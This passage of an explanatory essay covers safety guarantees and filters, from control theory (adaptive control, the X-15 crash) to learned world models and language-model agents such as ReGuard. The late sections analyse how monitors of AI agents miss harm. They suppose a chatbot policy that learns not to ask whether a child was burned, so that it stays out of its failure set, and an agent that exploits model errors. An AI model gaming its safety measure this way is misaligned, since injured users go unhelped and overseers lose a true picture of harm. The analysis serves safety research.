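The errors so far have been parametric, meaning that a number in the model was wrong. The car's engineer overestimated the braking, and the drone's engineers set the wind to zero. A structural error means that the model lacks a variable or a mechanism. For example, a model of a drone with a load hanging from a cable might include only the drone's position and speed. The drone can then move differently from the same position and speed, depending on which way the load is swinging.

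Models also often omit delay, which can make a drone with a large α swing back and forth across the line. Without a delay, raising α tightens the −ε/α bound, and at 4 per second the wind could push the drone only 25 centimetres past the line. But suppose the drone carries out each command half a second late while its operator keeps pushing it towards the wall. With α at 0.5, it still approaches the line smoothly, but with α at 4 it overshoots, retreats too far and comes back too fast. A standard calculation shows that the swings grow whenever α times the delay exceeds π/2, or about 1.57. With α at 4 the product is 2, and each full swing is nearly twice as large as the last until the motors reach their limits.

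Treating the delay as another ε doesn't help, because the amount by which it changes the rate of h depends on how much the controller has changed the command in the last half second. Unlike the 1 m/s wind, which doesn't depend on what the drone does, the error from the delay grows with the swings that the delay causes. The drone's top speed of 10 m/s limits this error to 20 m/s, which is still far more than the drone can counteract.

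Structural errors are usually harder to bound, but a small parametric error can do just as much damage if the design has no margin. LQG regulators are an example. They combine an estimator, which reconstructs the state from noisy measurements, with a feedback rule that minimises an average cost. When a controller can measure the whole state directly, the optimal feedback rule has guaranteed margins. It remains stable, for example, if the control action is only a little more than half as strong as the model assumes. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no margin is guaranteed when an estimator supplies the state, so a small parametric error can make some LQG designs unstable.

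The counterexample is an unstable system with two state variables and one measurement. With both design weights set to 1, the closed loop becomes unstable if the control action is about 6 per cent stronger than the estimator assumes. With both at 10,000, an excess of 0.01 per cent is enough, and the tolerance shrinks toward zero as the weights grow. Engineers at the time often increased these weights to try to make their designs less sensitive to errors. In every case, the controller is provably optimal and stable for the exact model, but the proof does not cover a system that differs slightly from the model, whereas the proof for the drone covers every wind up to 1 m/s.

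### Adaptive controllers and the dynamics they ignored

If the numbers in a model are uncertain, an adaptive controller can compensate as it runs by adjusting its gains, which determine how strongly it reacts to each signal. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several such controllers would stabilise any system in a broad class, without knowing the system's parameters in advance. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested what happens when the system lies just outside that class.

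Their main simulation used a system described by

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

where s is the symbol control engineers use for the rate of change. The first factor is the part for which the controller is designed, and it responds over about a second. The second factor is the ignored part. It reacts about fifteen times faster and leaves slow signals almost unchanged, so an engineer might reasonably omit it. The controller adjusts two gains, one on the command and one on the measured output, until the system behaves like a reference model, 3/(s + 3).

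The omission matters because, with the first factor alone, stronger corrective feedback never makes the loop unstable. When the second factor is included, a short calculation shows that a fixed feedback gain above about 17 does. Rohrs and colleagues started the gain at 0.65, well inside the stable range, and ran the following simulations, among others.

| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
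|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | none | no instability observed |
| constant 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| constant 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | output seems to settle, then unstable |
| 0 | constant 3 | output seems to settle, then unstable |

These failures have two mechanisms. At 16.1 radians per second, the full system's response lags the signal by half a cycle, so a correction meant to reduce the error increases it. The second mechanism is slower and works at any frequency. The controller changes each gain in proportion to the error multiplied by the corresponding signal. If both contain the same sine wave, their product contains sin², which averages one half rather than zero. The gain therefore keeps drifting in one direction, even while the output looks steady, until the real system becomes unstable. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time this takes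 is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining in the output, so halving the disturbance makes the failure take four times as long but does not prevent it.

The stability proofs all assumed that the designer knew the system's relative degree, roughly the number of stages of integration between the input and the output. It is one for the first factor alone but three for the full system, so the theorems, though still true, did not apply. They also provided no weaker guarantee, such as a limit on how large the output could become.

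Control theorists disagreed about how much this mattered in practice. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in an earlier report under the same title, concluded that existing adaptive algorithms could not be serious practical alternatives to other methods. The 1985 version is milder and allows for their use where engineers can fall back on a known stable controller or some other "safety net". In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, Karl Johan Åström attributed much of the problem to the test signals. A constant command contains only enough information to determine one gain, and the controller was adjusting two. In the example, a feedback gain of 1 with a command gain of 1.5 makes the output match a constant command, but so do 5 with 5.5 and 20 with 20.5. A small disturbance can move the gains through such equally good pairs until they make the real system unstable.

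Åström's solution is to use a command that varies slowly and strongly enough to determine both gains, or to stop adapting when the data are uninformative. Practical adaptive systems already did this. The paper agrees that such signals may help, but says they may make only an extremely small amount of modelling error tolerable. Both sides therefore accepted that the original theorems did not protect a physical system, but disagreed about how hard it would be to fix them. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, still describes robustness to unmodelled dynamics as a long-standing problem, and offers a solution for linear systems whose properties don't change over time and whose states the controller can measure.

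### The X-15 crash

A model can also become wrong suddenly because something breaks. One of the three X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, designed to keep its gains as high as possible. It raised them until the control signal began to oscillate, and then lowered them. On 15 November 1967 this aircraft broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

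Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the flight second by second. Starting one minute after launch, electrical arcing from the motor of a wingtip experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin. After three turns it came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 started driving the control surfaces back and forth to the limits of their travel, at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

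Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, simulated the aircraft and the MH-96 to see how this could have happened. They modelled the electrical disturbance by making one of the two control surfaces on the wings lose 80 per cent of its effectiveness. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path and spun, and the controller's gains oscillated. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking before the spin, or the recovery from it. They conclude that the controller could not adapt enough because the fault had made the aircraft too different from the model used in the control design.

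They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller for which they had a stability proof. It completed the manoeuvre despite the same fault, although the damaged surface could in effect move only 6 degrees each way instead of 30.

The MH-96 had no stability proof, as Dydek and colleagues point out, so the crash is not an example of a mathematical guarantee that failed. It is more useful as a test of what a proof would have added. Their claim that a modern controller would have made every X-15 flight safe goes too far. The new controller is designed to handle control surfaces that lose effectiveness and limits on how far they can move. The simulated fault is a loss of effectiveness, but nobody knows whether the real fault took this form. The paper's description of the control surfaces also leaves out any limit on how fast they can move, although the real ones were moving at their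 maximum speed in the final oscillation.

In 2008, Dydek and colleagues called the new controller "provably correct". The journal version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), calls it "gain-scheduled, magnitude-saturation-accommodating". The later name is clumsier but better, because it specifies which limitation the controller can handle.

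### Repairs and what they still assume

Robust barrier functions require that the error never exceed ε and that the controller be strong enough to counter it. With input-to-state safety, engineers can calculate the violation after measuring the error instead of choosing ε in advance. This method still requires that the error have some bound and that the enlarged set contain no failures. For the drone, both methods depend on a claim about the strongest wind that will ever blow near that wall.

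Online estimation replaces a cautious fixed bound with a measurement, as when the simulated car in the lane-keeping study detected that the road was icy. This method assumes that the model has the right structure and only its parameters are unknown, that the system can estimate the parameters faster than they change, and that the data are informative. The last condition can be hard to meet. A driver who brakes gently at 1 m/s² learns little about whether the tyres could deliver 8 m/s², because dry and wet roads can both provide 1 m/s². Cosner also uses machine learning to reduce uncertainty and to choose how much robustness to demand, and he acknowledges that this may sacrifice the formal guarantee.

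Engineers can also derive the bound statistically. Suppose they test the brakes 300 times in conditions sampled at random from those the car will meet, and the error never exceeds ε. They can then be 95 per cent confident that the error will exceed ε in at most 1 per cent of such cases. This assumes that future conditions resemble the sample. If all 300 tests took place in summer, they provide no such assurance about winter. Errors in a learned model of the world raise the same problem on a much larger scale.

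Some disturbances have no useful upper limit. For these, Cosner bounds the probability of leaving the safe set using supermartingales, which are random quantities whose expected next value is never higher than their present one. Suppose the drone's h can never exceed 10 metres, and let w = 10 − h. The drone is at the line when w reaches 10. If w is a supermartingale, the chance that this ever happens is at most w's starting value divided by 10, so a drone that starts with h at 9 metres has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever reaching the line. Whether w is a supermartingale depends on the distribution of the gusts. Cosner used generative models to capture the uncertainty for robots that included a quadrotor with a slung load and a walking humanoid. The guarantee then assumes that the modelled distribution is close enough to the real one.

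A runtime monitor can check the model during operation by comparing the predicted change in h with the observed one, and hand over to a backup controller if they differ by more than ε. This can catch structural errors that nobody anticipated, because the comparison doesn't depend on the cause of the discrepancy. But the alarm has to come while the real system can still recover, and the backup must work under the dynamics that caused the alarm. On the wet road, if the monitor gets no data on the brakes until the filter first applies them at 45 metres, the alarm comes five metres too late.

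A person or an automatic system also has to act on the alarm. In the X-15, two malfunction lights came on about two and a half minutes before the spin. Ground control acknowledged the report from the pilot, Adams, but kept telling him that the flight looked good. Barshi and colleagues think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission when the signs of malfunction were clear, and that the final oscillations would probably not have occurred if Adams had disengaged the MH-96 when he switched to manual control.

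Large systems have too many parts for a single model, so engineers sometimes divide the proof. In assume-guarantee composition, each part has a guarantee that holds if the other parts meet theirs. A tyre maker might guarantee a certain grip on any road above a stated level of friction, a brake maker might guarantee 4 m/s² of braking given that grip, and the filter's designer could use both to guarantee that the car stops in time. The result still depends on the road's friction, which nobody guarantees. The method also assumes that the parts affect each other only in the ways listed, which can be wrong. In the X-15, an experiment on the wingtip disturbed the flight controls through the electrical supply. Management had not required environmental tests of such equipment because it did not class it as "flight critical".

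### Choosing between "weakens" and "voids"

An error weakens a guarantee if a theorem still supports a true statement about the real system, but with a worse bound or probability. For example, the drone stays within two metres of the safe side of its line, or the probability of harm is 10 per cent instead of zero. An error voids the guarantee if no such statement follows, as happened with the adaptive controllers and happens with Doyle's regulators at an error of 6 per cent or less. Whether an error voids a guarantee therefore doesn't depend on its size or on whether it is parametric or structural.

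Whether an error weakens or voids the guarantee depends on what the engineers have established. On the same wet road, a certificate that assumes braking of at least 8 m/s² is void, while one that assumes at least 4 m/s² still holds. If the engineers later prove that the brakes never deliver less than 4 m/s², they can replace the first certificate with the second, which guarantees only a longer stopping distance. A system may still work well after its guarantee is void. The adaptive controller in the second row of the simulation table did not meet the conditions of its theorem but remained stable throughout the run. Without a valid guarantee, however, the evidence for safety has to come from other sources, such as tests or a backup whose own proof still applies.

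All of these repairs make the guarantee depend on a claim about how wrong the model can be, rather than on the model being exact. This is often progress, because a mechanic with a wet test track can measure a car's weakest braking without understanding the chemistry of its tyres. The measurement includes the effects of everything the model left out, but only under the conditions tested. Engineers who tested the adaptive controller only with a command at 8 radians per second and no disturbance would have found nothing wrong, yet it failed at 16.1. Ordinary disturbances produce conditions that cause failure by chance, but an agent that benefits from errors in the model might look for them.

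## Certificates computed inside a learned world model

When a robot lifts an open bag of sweets, the outcome depends on how the bag bends and how the sweets slide inside it. Engineers have simple equations for the braking car but not for this, and "the sweets have spilled" is hard to express as a formula. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore trained neural networks to supply both the dynamics model and the failure set. They call the result a latent safety filter. "Latent" means that the state is learned too. The network develops its own description of the scene during training instead of using variables that engineers chose.

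### From camera images to a safety value

The filter has four parts:

1. An encoder turns camera images into a list of numbers. This encoding, z, takes the place of the state.
2. A transition model predicts the next encoding from the present one and the robot's action. Together with the encoder, it forms the world model.
3. A classifier gives each encoding a score ℓ(z), which is below zero for failures. It learns this from images that people have labelled, in this case according to whether sweets had visibly spilled.
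4. A safety value V(z) gives the worst score the robot would encounter from now on if it acted as safely as possible.

The safety value has to satisfy

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)}

where z′ is the predicted next encoding and the maximum is over all actions. Suppose the present score is 0.8. If the robot lowers the bag, the predicted scores never fall below 0.5, but if it keeps pulling they reach −0.3. The best action gives 0.5, so V is 0.5. If every action led to a negative score, V would be negative even with all the sweets still in the bag, like the rock in mid-air.

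V does the same job as h. For the braking car, with the distance to the obstacle as the score and the exact dynamics as the model, V equals the h derived earlier. But one of the encodings that Nakamura and colleagues use contains 544 numbers, far too many to calculate V exactly. They approximate V by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, using only futures that the world model predicts. The learning also produces the fallback policy for a switching filter, which intervenes when the predicted V after a proposed action is at or below a small threshold.

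Labelling images is a good way to specify a spill, because people can recognise one much more easily than they can define it. But the resulting certificate is an approximation, because the failure set and the dynamics are both learned. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation has no formal assurances, since the world model, the classifier and V can each be wrong.

### Tests with a car, blocks and sweets

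Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that has to steer around a circular obstacle, because this problem has an exact solution. Using only images and the car's heading, the filter classified about 98 per cent of states correctly as safe or unsafe. A filter with access to the true state and dynamics did equally well. From 250 starting states where the car could avoid the obstacle, the first filter's fallback policy avoided it 240 times and the second's 246 times.

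They then removed right turns from the training data. The new filter rejected states from which the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right, because the model did not include that escape. This error made the filter too cautious, but a model that omits a hazard can make a filter too permissive.

In another simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. The arm knocked over a red block in 36 per cent of 50 attempts without a filter and in 20 per cent with the filter. An alternative filter that estimates the risk of failure reduced the rate to 22 per cent at its stricter setting, but left 70 per cent of attempts unfinished. In one failure, the classifier did not detect anything until the blocks had fallen at step 28, whereas V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

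For the experiment with sweets, the researchers trained the world model on 1,300 recordings of a real arm handling a bag of Skittles, including 150 demonstrations in which it spilled some. They then tested the filter with a deliberately bad controller that lifts the bag by its closed end. This controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved a single sweet. A good controller spilled one sweet in 15 attempts, with or without the filter.

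The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented the bags as similar, while the transition model had not learned how the stiffer ones move. These results are encouraging for a task with no usable equations, but a few tests cannot prove that the filter keeps every path safe.

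### Imagined escapes

A world model can also predict an escape that doesn't exist. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that must avoid two regions. The world model's training data doesn't include what happens when the car enters one of them. For a drive into that region, the model predicts that the car will suddenly jump to a safe place, so the safety filter can approve the drive.

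The formula for V makes such errors worse. Because it takes the maximum over all actions, a single action with a falsely favourable prediction is enough to make a state look safe, and the fallback policy will then choose that action.

Seo and colleagues address this by training several networks to make the same prediction and measuring how much they disagree. The networks should disagree more where training data are scarce. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the filter treats the transition as a failure and tries to avoid it. The filter has to judge the whole transition because the imagined jump ends in a familiar state. In a test where the training data never entered the failure region, this filter identified 95 per cent of unsafe states, compared with 56 per cent for a filter that checked only whether predicted encodings looked familiar.

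They also simulated an arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while leaving the top block resting on the bottom one. The results for 1,000 starting positions were:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Latent safety filter that avoids disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The lower failure rate came with many more interventions. The last filter overrode the controller 38 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the plain latent filter.

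Seo and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses recordings held back from training. It guarantees that in most new recordings of the same kind, nearly all transitions will stay below the threshold. This limits false alarms, but it can't limit missed ones, because the held-back recordings contain no examples of what the data never covered. The rate of missed alarms can be very sensitive to the threshold. In the car test, raising it by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states identified from 95 to 43 per cent.

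The detector is itself learned, so it can be wrong in the same places as the world model. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated slippery patch on which the car moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks had all learned from data without the patch and made the same wrong prediction, so their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem when Dreamer, a widely used type of world model, predicts far ahead. The imagined states drift towards regions that the training data cover well, so the disagreement shrinks even as the predictions move further from reality.

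### Widening the prediction by the observed error

Cao and Bansal's filter measures the model's prediction error at each step by comparing the encoding the model predicted with the encoding of the image that arrives. It uses the errors so far to choose a radius, then scores the proposed action by the lowest V among all encodings within that radius of the next prediction.

For example, suppose the predicted next encoding has a V of 0.4 and the filter intervenes at 0.15 or below. The plain filter would allow the action, but the new filter blocks it if the set of encodings within the radius includes one with a V of 0.1. The new filter tends to widen the set after an error larger than the radius and can narrow it again after smaller errors. A fixed cap prevents the set from growing to include encodings that make no physical sense.

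On the slippery patch, the measured error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal also tested a real robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 recorded failures under each of three conditions and counted how many each filter prevented. When the arm jerked the tomato out, both their filter and the disagreement filter prevented many failures. When the images arrived ten steps late, their filter still prevented many, while the best alternative prevented half as many. They suggest that the disagreement filter reacted too little because late images still look familiar. In a simulated task with a vase, the disagreement filter had the fewest failures after the researchers altered the timing, but it often stalled before finishing.

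Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the error exceeds the radius. With the settings of the tomato experiment, there is a probability of at least 75 per cent that the share of steps with too large an error is no more than 45 per cent plus 17/T, where T is the number of steps. A ten-second run at 15 steps per second has 150 steps, so the theorem allows too large an error at up to 84 of them. Stricter settings would lower this number, but no setting limits how large the error can be at those steps, and one large error can be enough to knock over a vase. By contrast, the bound for the drone in the wind relied on a limit that held at every moment.

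The filter can also be wrong when the true next encoding lies within the radius. Widening the set corrects for an error in the next step, but V also depends on predictions of later steps. On the slippery patch, V is still computed as if the car will move at its normal speed, so it can be too high throughout the set. Cao and Bansal say that the method provides no formal safety guarantee.

### A hot pan and a cold pan

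Comparing encodings can't reveal anything that the encodings leave out. Suppose a robot has to keep a pan below 72°C, and two pans that look identical are at 50°C and 71°C. Leaving the pan on the hotplate for another minute is safe only for the cooler one. If the encoding omits temperature, the filter receives the same input for both pans. Whatever classifier it uses, it must either refuse the action for both, and take the cool pan off for no reason, or allow it for both and let the hot one overheat.

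Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tried this with a real robot and a pan of wax. The robot failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials when its filter used only a colour camera, but lifted it every time when the filter also used an infrared camera. The colour-only filter often intervened early, but its fallback policy left the pan on the hotplate, apparently because the model had not learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating.

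They then trained a third model to predict infrared images from colour ones. Using only the colour camera, the resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. However, it still could not detect when lifting was necessary, so it acted earlier and at more varied temperatures than the filter with infrared.

Kim and colleagues' other experiment used an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty. The model without a touch sensor rated a spill unlikely for more than half of the movements that then caused one. They used conformal prediction to choose stricter thresholds, meant to let through only about 12 per cent of spills. With a full bottle, the filters with and without touch both allowed the pour in 14 per cent of 50 trials. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed it in 60 per cent of trials and the one without in 18 per cent.

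A colour camera can't record the temperature or the rice, but an encoder can also discard something plainly visible in the images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Towards Safe World Models*, that an encoding may contain enough information for the task but not enough for safety. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this with a simulated ball in a maze. The images show a block in the ball's way, but the encoder learns mainly by predicting its own next encoding, which it can do without keeping track of the block.

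The test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and allowing it in the other 116.

To measure how much caution an encoding imposes, Mootz and colleagues sort recorded cases into groups with similar encodings and actions. The overlap is the share of safe cases whose group also contains an unsafe one. Suppose a robot has left copper pans on the hotplate 40 times, always safely, and steel pans 60 times, with 10 overheating. If the encoding shows only the metal, the 50 safe cases with steel pans share a group with the 10 failures. The overlap is 50 out of 90 safe cases, or 56 per cent. To prevent every recorded failure, a filter that makes one decision per group has to refuse all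 50 as well.

For the maze, they compared three encoders and calibrated each filter to let through about 2 per cent of unsafe actions:

| Encoder | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block collisions allowed | Scene pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| World model's own, also trained on safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 10% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 86% |

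These percentages are not limits on what the filters can do, because the overlap depends on how finely the actions are grouped, and a trained classifier can make distinctions within a group. But the filter that used the separate encoder was clearly better. With it, the ball reached 72 per cent of reachable goals, the same as with no filter, and the share of runs that ended in a collision with the block fell from 11 to 1 per cent. With the filter that used the world model's own encoding, the ball reached only 39 per cent of reachable goals.

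The table also shows that the first filter meets the 2 per cent target overall yet allows 15 per cent of collisions with the block, because the target is an average over all hazards and most of them don't involve the block. The calibration guarantee also applies to only one action at a time. If a planner proposes 30 unsafe actions and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is about 45 per cent. Mootz and colleagues calibrated the filters on random actions, whereas a planner chooses its actions to reach a goal.

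### What a certificate can say about hidden quantities

In some cases, no check on the encodings can help. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) simulated a cart that balances a pole while staying on a four-metre track. Their encoder keeps the pole's angle and motion but drops the cart's position and speed. They compared two runs with the same initial pole angle. In one, the cart started at rest in the middle of the track, and in the other it was already moving and started near one end. The encodings and prediction errors were identical throughout, but the carts left the track at opposite ends, one after 9 seconds and the other after 1.8. No monitor that receives only encodings and actions can distinguish these runs.

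If the hidden quantity stays within limits, a certificate can still be useful. Mootz and colleagues prove that true safety, h, then never falls below

−(Lγ/α + D)

where γ is the largest error in the predicted motion of the encoding, L is the steepest slope of the certificate, and α is the rate in the barrier condition. The first term has the same form as the drone's −ε/α. D is the largest amount by which true safety can fall short of the value that the certificate assumes for a given encoding. For the pan, h is 72 minus the temperature. If the certificate assumes that a pan is at 60°C but pans that look the same can be as hot as 68°C, D is 8 degrees. With that spread and no prediction error, the filter should approve only pans whose assumed temperature is 64°C or less.

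A small prediction error does not imply a small D. Mootz and colleagues trained 60 encoders for the cart, half of them with an extra requirement that the cart's position be recoverable from the encoding. With their estimates of both terms, the bound could show that the cart was safe in some region for 29 of these 30 encoders, but for none of the 29 ordinary encoders in the comparison. The encoders with the extra requirement had a slightly higher prediction error on average, so an engineer who chose the model with the best predictions could easily have picked one that was useless for certification.

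To estimate D, the researchers needed the cart's true position, which the simulator provided. Measuring the overlap requires only labelled outcomes, so it is easier to do outside a simulator, but someone still has to notice the harm and label it. If nobody records that some pans overheated, the hot and cold pans share an encoding and are all labelled "safe", so the measured overlap is zero.

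## Safety filters for language-model agents and the people they advise

A chatbot that helps a child make popcorn only produces text. The child acts on it, and any burn happens in a kitchen the chatbot can't observe. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, proposed extending safety filters to such cases. They treat a conversation as a dynamical system in which the AI's outputs and the person's responses together determine what happens next. They define safety as always meeting the person's critical needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin. The AI should pursue the person's values as well as it can within these constraints.

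### What the human-AI theorem promises

The full state consists of the world, the person's beliefs and intentions, and the AI's internal state, z. For a chatbot, z might be the network's encoding of the conversation so far. Because the AI has direct access only to z, the framework needs two failure sets. The true failure set contains every combination of world and person in which a critical need is violated. The inferred failure set, F, contains every internal state in which the AI assesses that such a violation may have occurred. A driver-assistance system can detect a collision, so the two sets can match closely for collisions. Bajcsy and Fisac contrast this with a chatbot that makes a racist remark and may not detect its effect on the user.

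Designers also have to assume a set of actions, A(z), that the person might take when the AI's internal state is z. At its widest, this set includes everything a person could do. A narrower set might leave out actions that the person knows are dangerous.

The filter has the same three parts as one for a vehicle: a fallback policy π, a monitor Δ and a rule for intervening. The monitor's score Δ(z, a) is at least zero if the fallback could still keep the AI's internal state out of F after the action a, whatever the person does within the assumed range. Bajcsy and Fisac's Theorem 1 then states:

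If Δ(z₀, π(z₀)) ≥ 0 and the person's action is in A(z_t) at every step t, then z_t ∉ F for all t ≥ 0.

If the fallback is safe at the start and people behave as assumed, the AI's internal state never enters the inferred failure set. Like the guarantees for vehicles, this one holds whatever model proposes the actions. It also holds for any fallback, as long as the monitor accurately predicts whether that fallback will succeed.

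This case has one advantage over the braking car. The dynamics in the theorem are the rule the network uses to update its internal state, and a computer can run that rule exactly. The uncertainty is about which replies and observations will arrive and how well z reflects what is happening in the kitchen.

To find the best fallback, Bajcsy and Fisac set up a game between the AI and a virtual adversary, who always chooses the most harmful human action in the assumed range. Their equation for the game takes the worst case over human actions but the average over the AI's observations. Suppose a reply leads to one of two equally likely observations, with safety values of 3 and −1. The average is 1, so the filter allows the reply, but half the time the reply leads to a state from which the fallback can't guarantee safety. A monitor based on this average would not satisfy the theorem's condition.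 More broadly, Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that filters with learned components will probably provide only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future.

### How the theorem can hold while the user is harmed

This case adapts one of their example conversations. Suppose F contains every conversation that includes a suggestion to put metal in the microwave, and the child follows all the instructions.

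| Event | True failure? | In the inferred failure set? |
|---|---|---|
| The child asks how to make popcorn | no | no |
| The filter changes "a bowl" to "a microwave-safe glass bowl" | no | no |
| The chatbot recommends covering the bowl with a plate and heating it for four minutes | no | no |
| The child lifts the plate, and steam scalds their hand | yes | no |
| The child types "Great, thanks!" | yes | no |

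The theorem's conditions and conclusion all hold, and the filter prevented one accident. But no one mentions the burn in the conversation, so z never enters F.

The theorem would protect the child's hand if, in addition, the AI's estimate of what might be happening always included what is really happening, and F contained every internal state compatible with harm. The requirement on F is very demanding, because "Great, thanks!" is compatible with a burnt hand, as is almost any conversation about cooking. When Bajcsy and Fisac showed GPT-4 the original conversation, it replied that harm was possible and mentioned steam under the plate. Asking a model in this way is useful for finding gaps in F, but if F included every conversation in which harm is possible, the chatbot could hardly help anyone cook.

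A more practical definition of F can discourage the AI from finding out about harm. Suppose F contains the states in which the estimated chance of injury is above 50 per cent, and this recipe burns one child in twenty. If the chatbot asks about burns and the children answer honestly, one conversation in twenty enters F. If it doesn't ask, the estimate stays at 5 per cent and no conversation enters F. A fallback policy trained to stay out of F would learn not to ask, even though asking would let the chatbot recommend cold water.

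Designers face a similar dilemma when they choose what range of behaviour to assume. If they assume that the child will use a glass bowl when told to, the theorem does not cover a child who takes a metal one because the glass bowls are in the dishwasher. If they also allow for a child who ignores all advice, that child might microwave metal whatever the chatbot writes, so no reply passes the monitor. The safe set is then empty, as it was for the drone in a wind too strong for its motors.

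### ReGuard: learning from outcomes

In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), Pandya, Bland and colleagues, including Bajcsy and Fisac, built a filter of this kind called ReGuard and tested it in three simulations. They define failure by outcomes, such as a collision or an overspent budget, rather than by the wording of the AI's output. ReGuard is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, that they trained further by reinforcement learning. The simulator provides the distance to failure after each action, and ReGuard learns a safety value from it, as the latent filters in robotics do.

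In the first simulation, the model reads a text description of a car's position, its heading and two obstacles. The car moves at 10 m/s, and every half second the model chooses to steer left, right or straight ahead. The proceedings version of the paper, presented at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, calls driving a standard toy problem, and Pandya and colleagues chose it because they could compute a nearly ideal filter for comparison. These are the results when each system steers throughout:

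| System | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came fairly close to matching the filter that has access to the true state, although ReGuard had only text. The comparison with GPT-5 and GPT-4o is less informative, because newer models with more time to reason might do much better.

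The monitor was the weaker part, correctly flagging only 56 per cent of the proposed actions after which ReGuard's own fallback would fail. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the monitor overestimates the fallback's ability to recover. Theorem 1 depends on the monitor predicting this ability accurately, so it does not apply to ReGuard as trained, and they claim no formal guarantee.

They also used ReGuard as a switching filter for three other language models and compared it with a version of LlamaGuard, a classifier that normally detects unsafe text. They retrained LlamaGuard to predict whether the next action would cause a failure and to stop the simulation if so. This produced the fewest failures, but a real car moving at speed has no equivalent to stopping the simulation. Pairing LlamaGuard with a separate recovery policy didn't substantially improve the success rate, because a monitor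 that looks only one step ahead often detects the danger too late for the car to recover.

Irrecoverable states also occur in online shopping. In the second simulation, an assistant had to bring a shopping cart below $50 by removing at most five items. One cart held seven items totaling $469.89. A Llama model without a filter removed items costing $68.50 and $23.95 and could still have succeeded, but then it removed one costing $14.47. It had two removals left, and the two cheapest remaining items cost $50.99 together ($34.00 and $16.99), so it could no longer get below $50. ReGuard got the same cart down to $40.94.

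ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, compared with five for the same model before training, but GPT-4o also succeeded with seven without special training. Eight carts are too few to establish much. The failure set is defined only by the total price, so an assistant that keeps a joystick and removes the user's medicine can count as safe.

### When the filter can only give advice

In the third simulation, ReGuard advised a driver played by another language model. Pandya and colleagues put the correct action in ReGuard's prompt, so ReGuard only had to persuade the driver to take it. They tested two versions of the driver, one with no special instructions and one with instructions to follow advice only if it sounded very urgent and otherwise to choose a different action from the one recommended. ReGuard's prompt also explained the second driver's instructions.

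| Adviser | Failures with the ordinary driver | Failures with the driver who heeds only urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.6% | 56.7% |
| ReGuard | 15.1% | 46.5% |

Training made little difference with the ordinary driver, because the original model could already pass on the right answer. ReGuard failed with the other driver in nearly half of all runs, even though it had information on both the right action and how to persuade the driver. These figures therefore measure persuasion and provide little evidence about whether an adviser could work out a safe action on its own.

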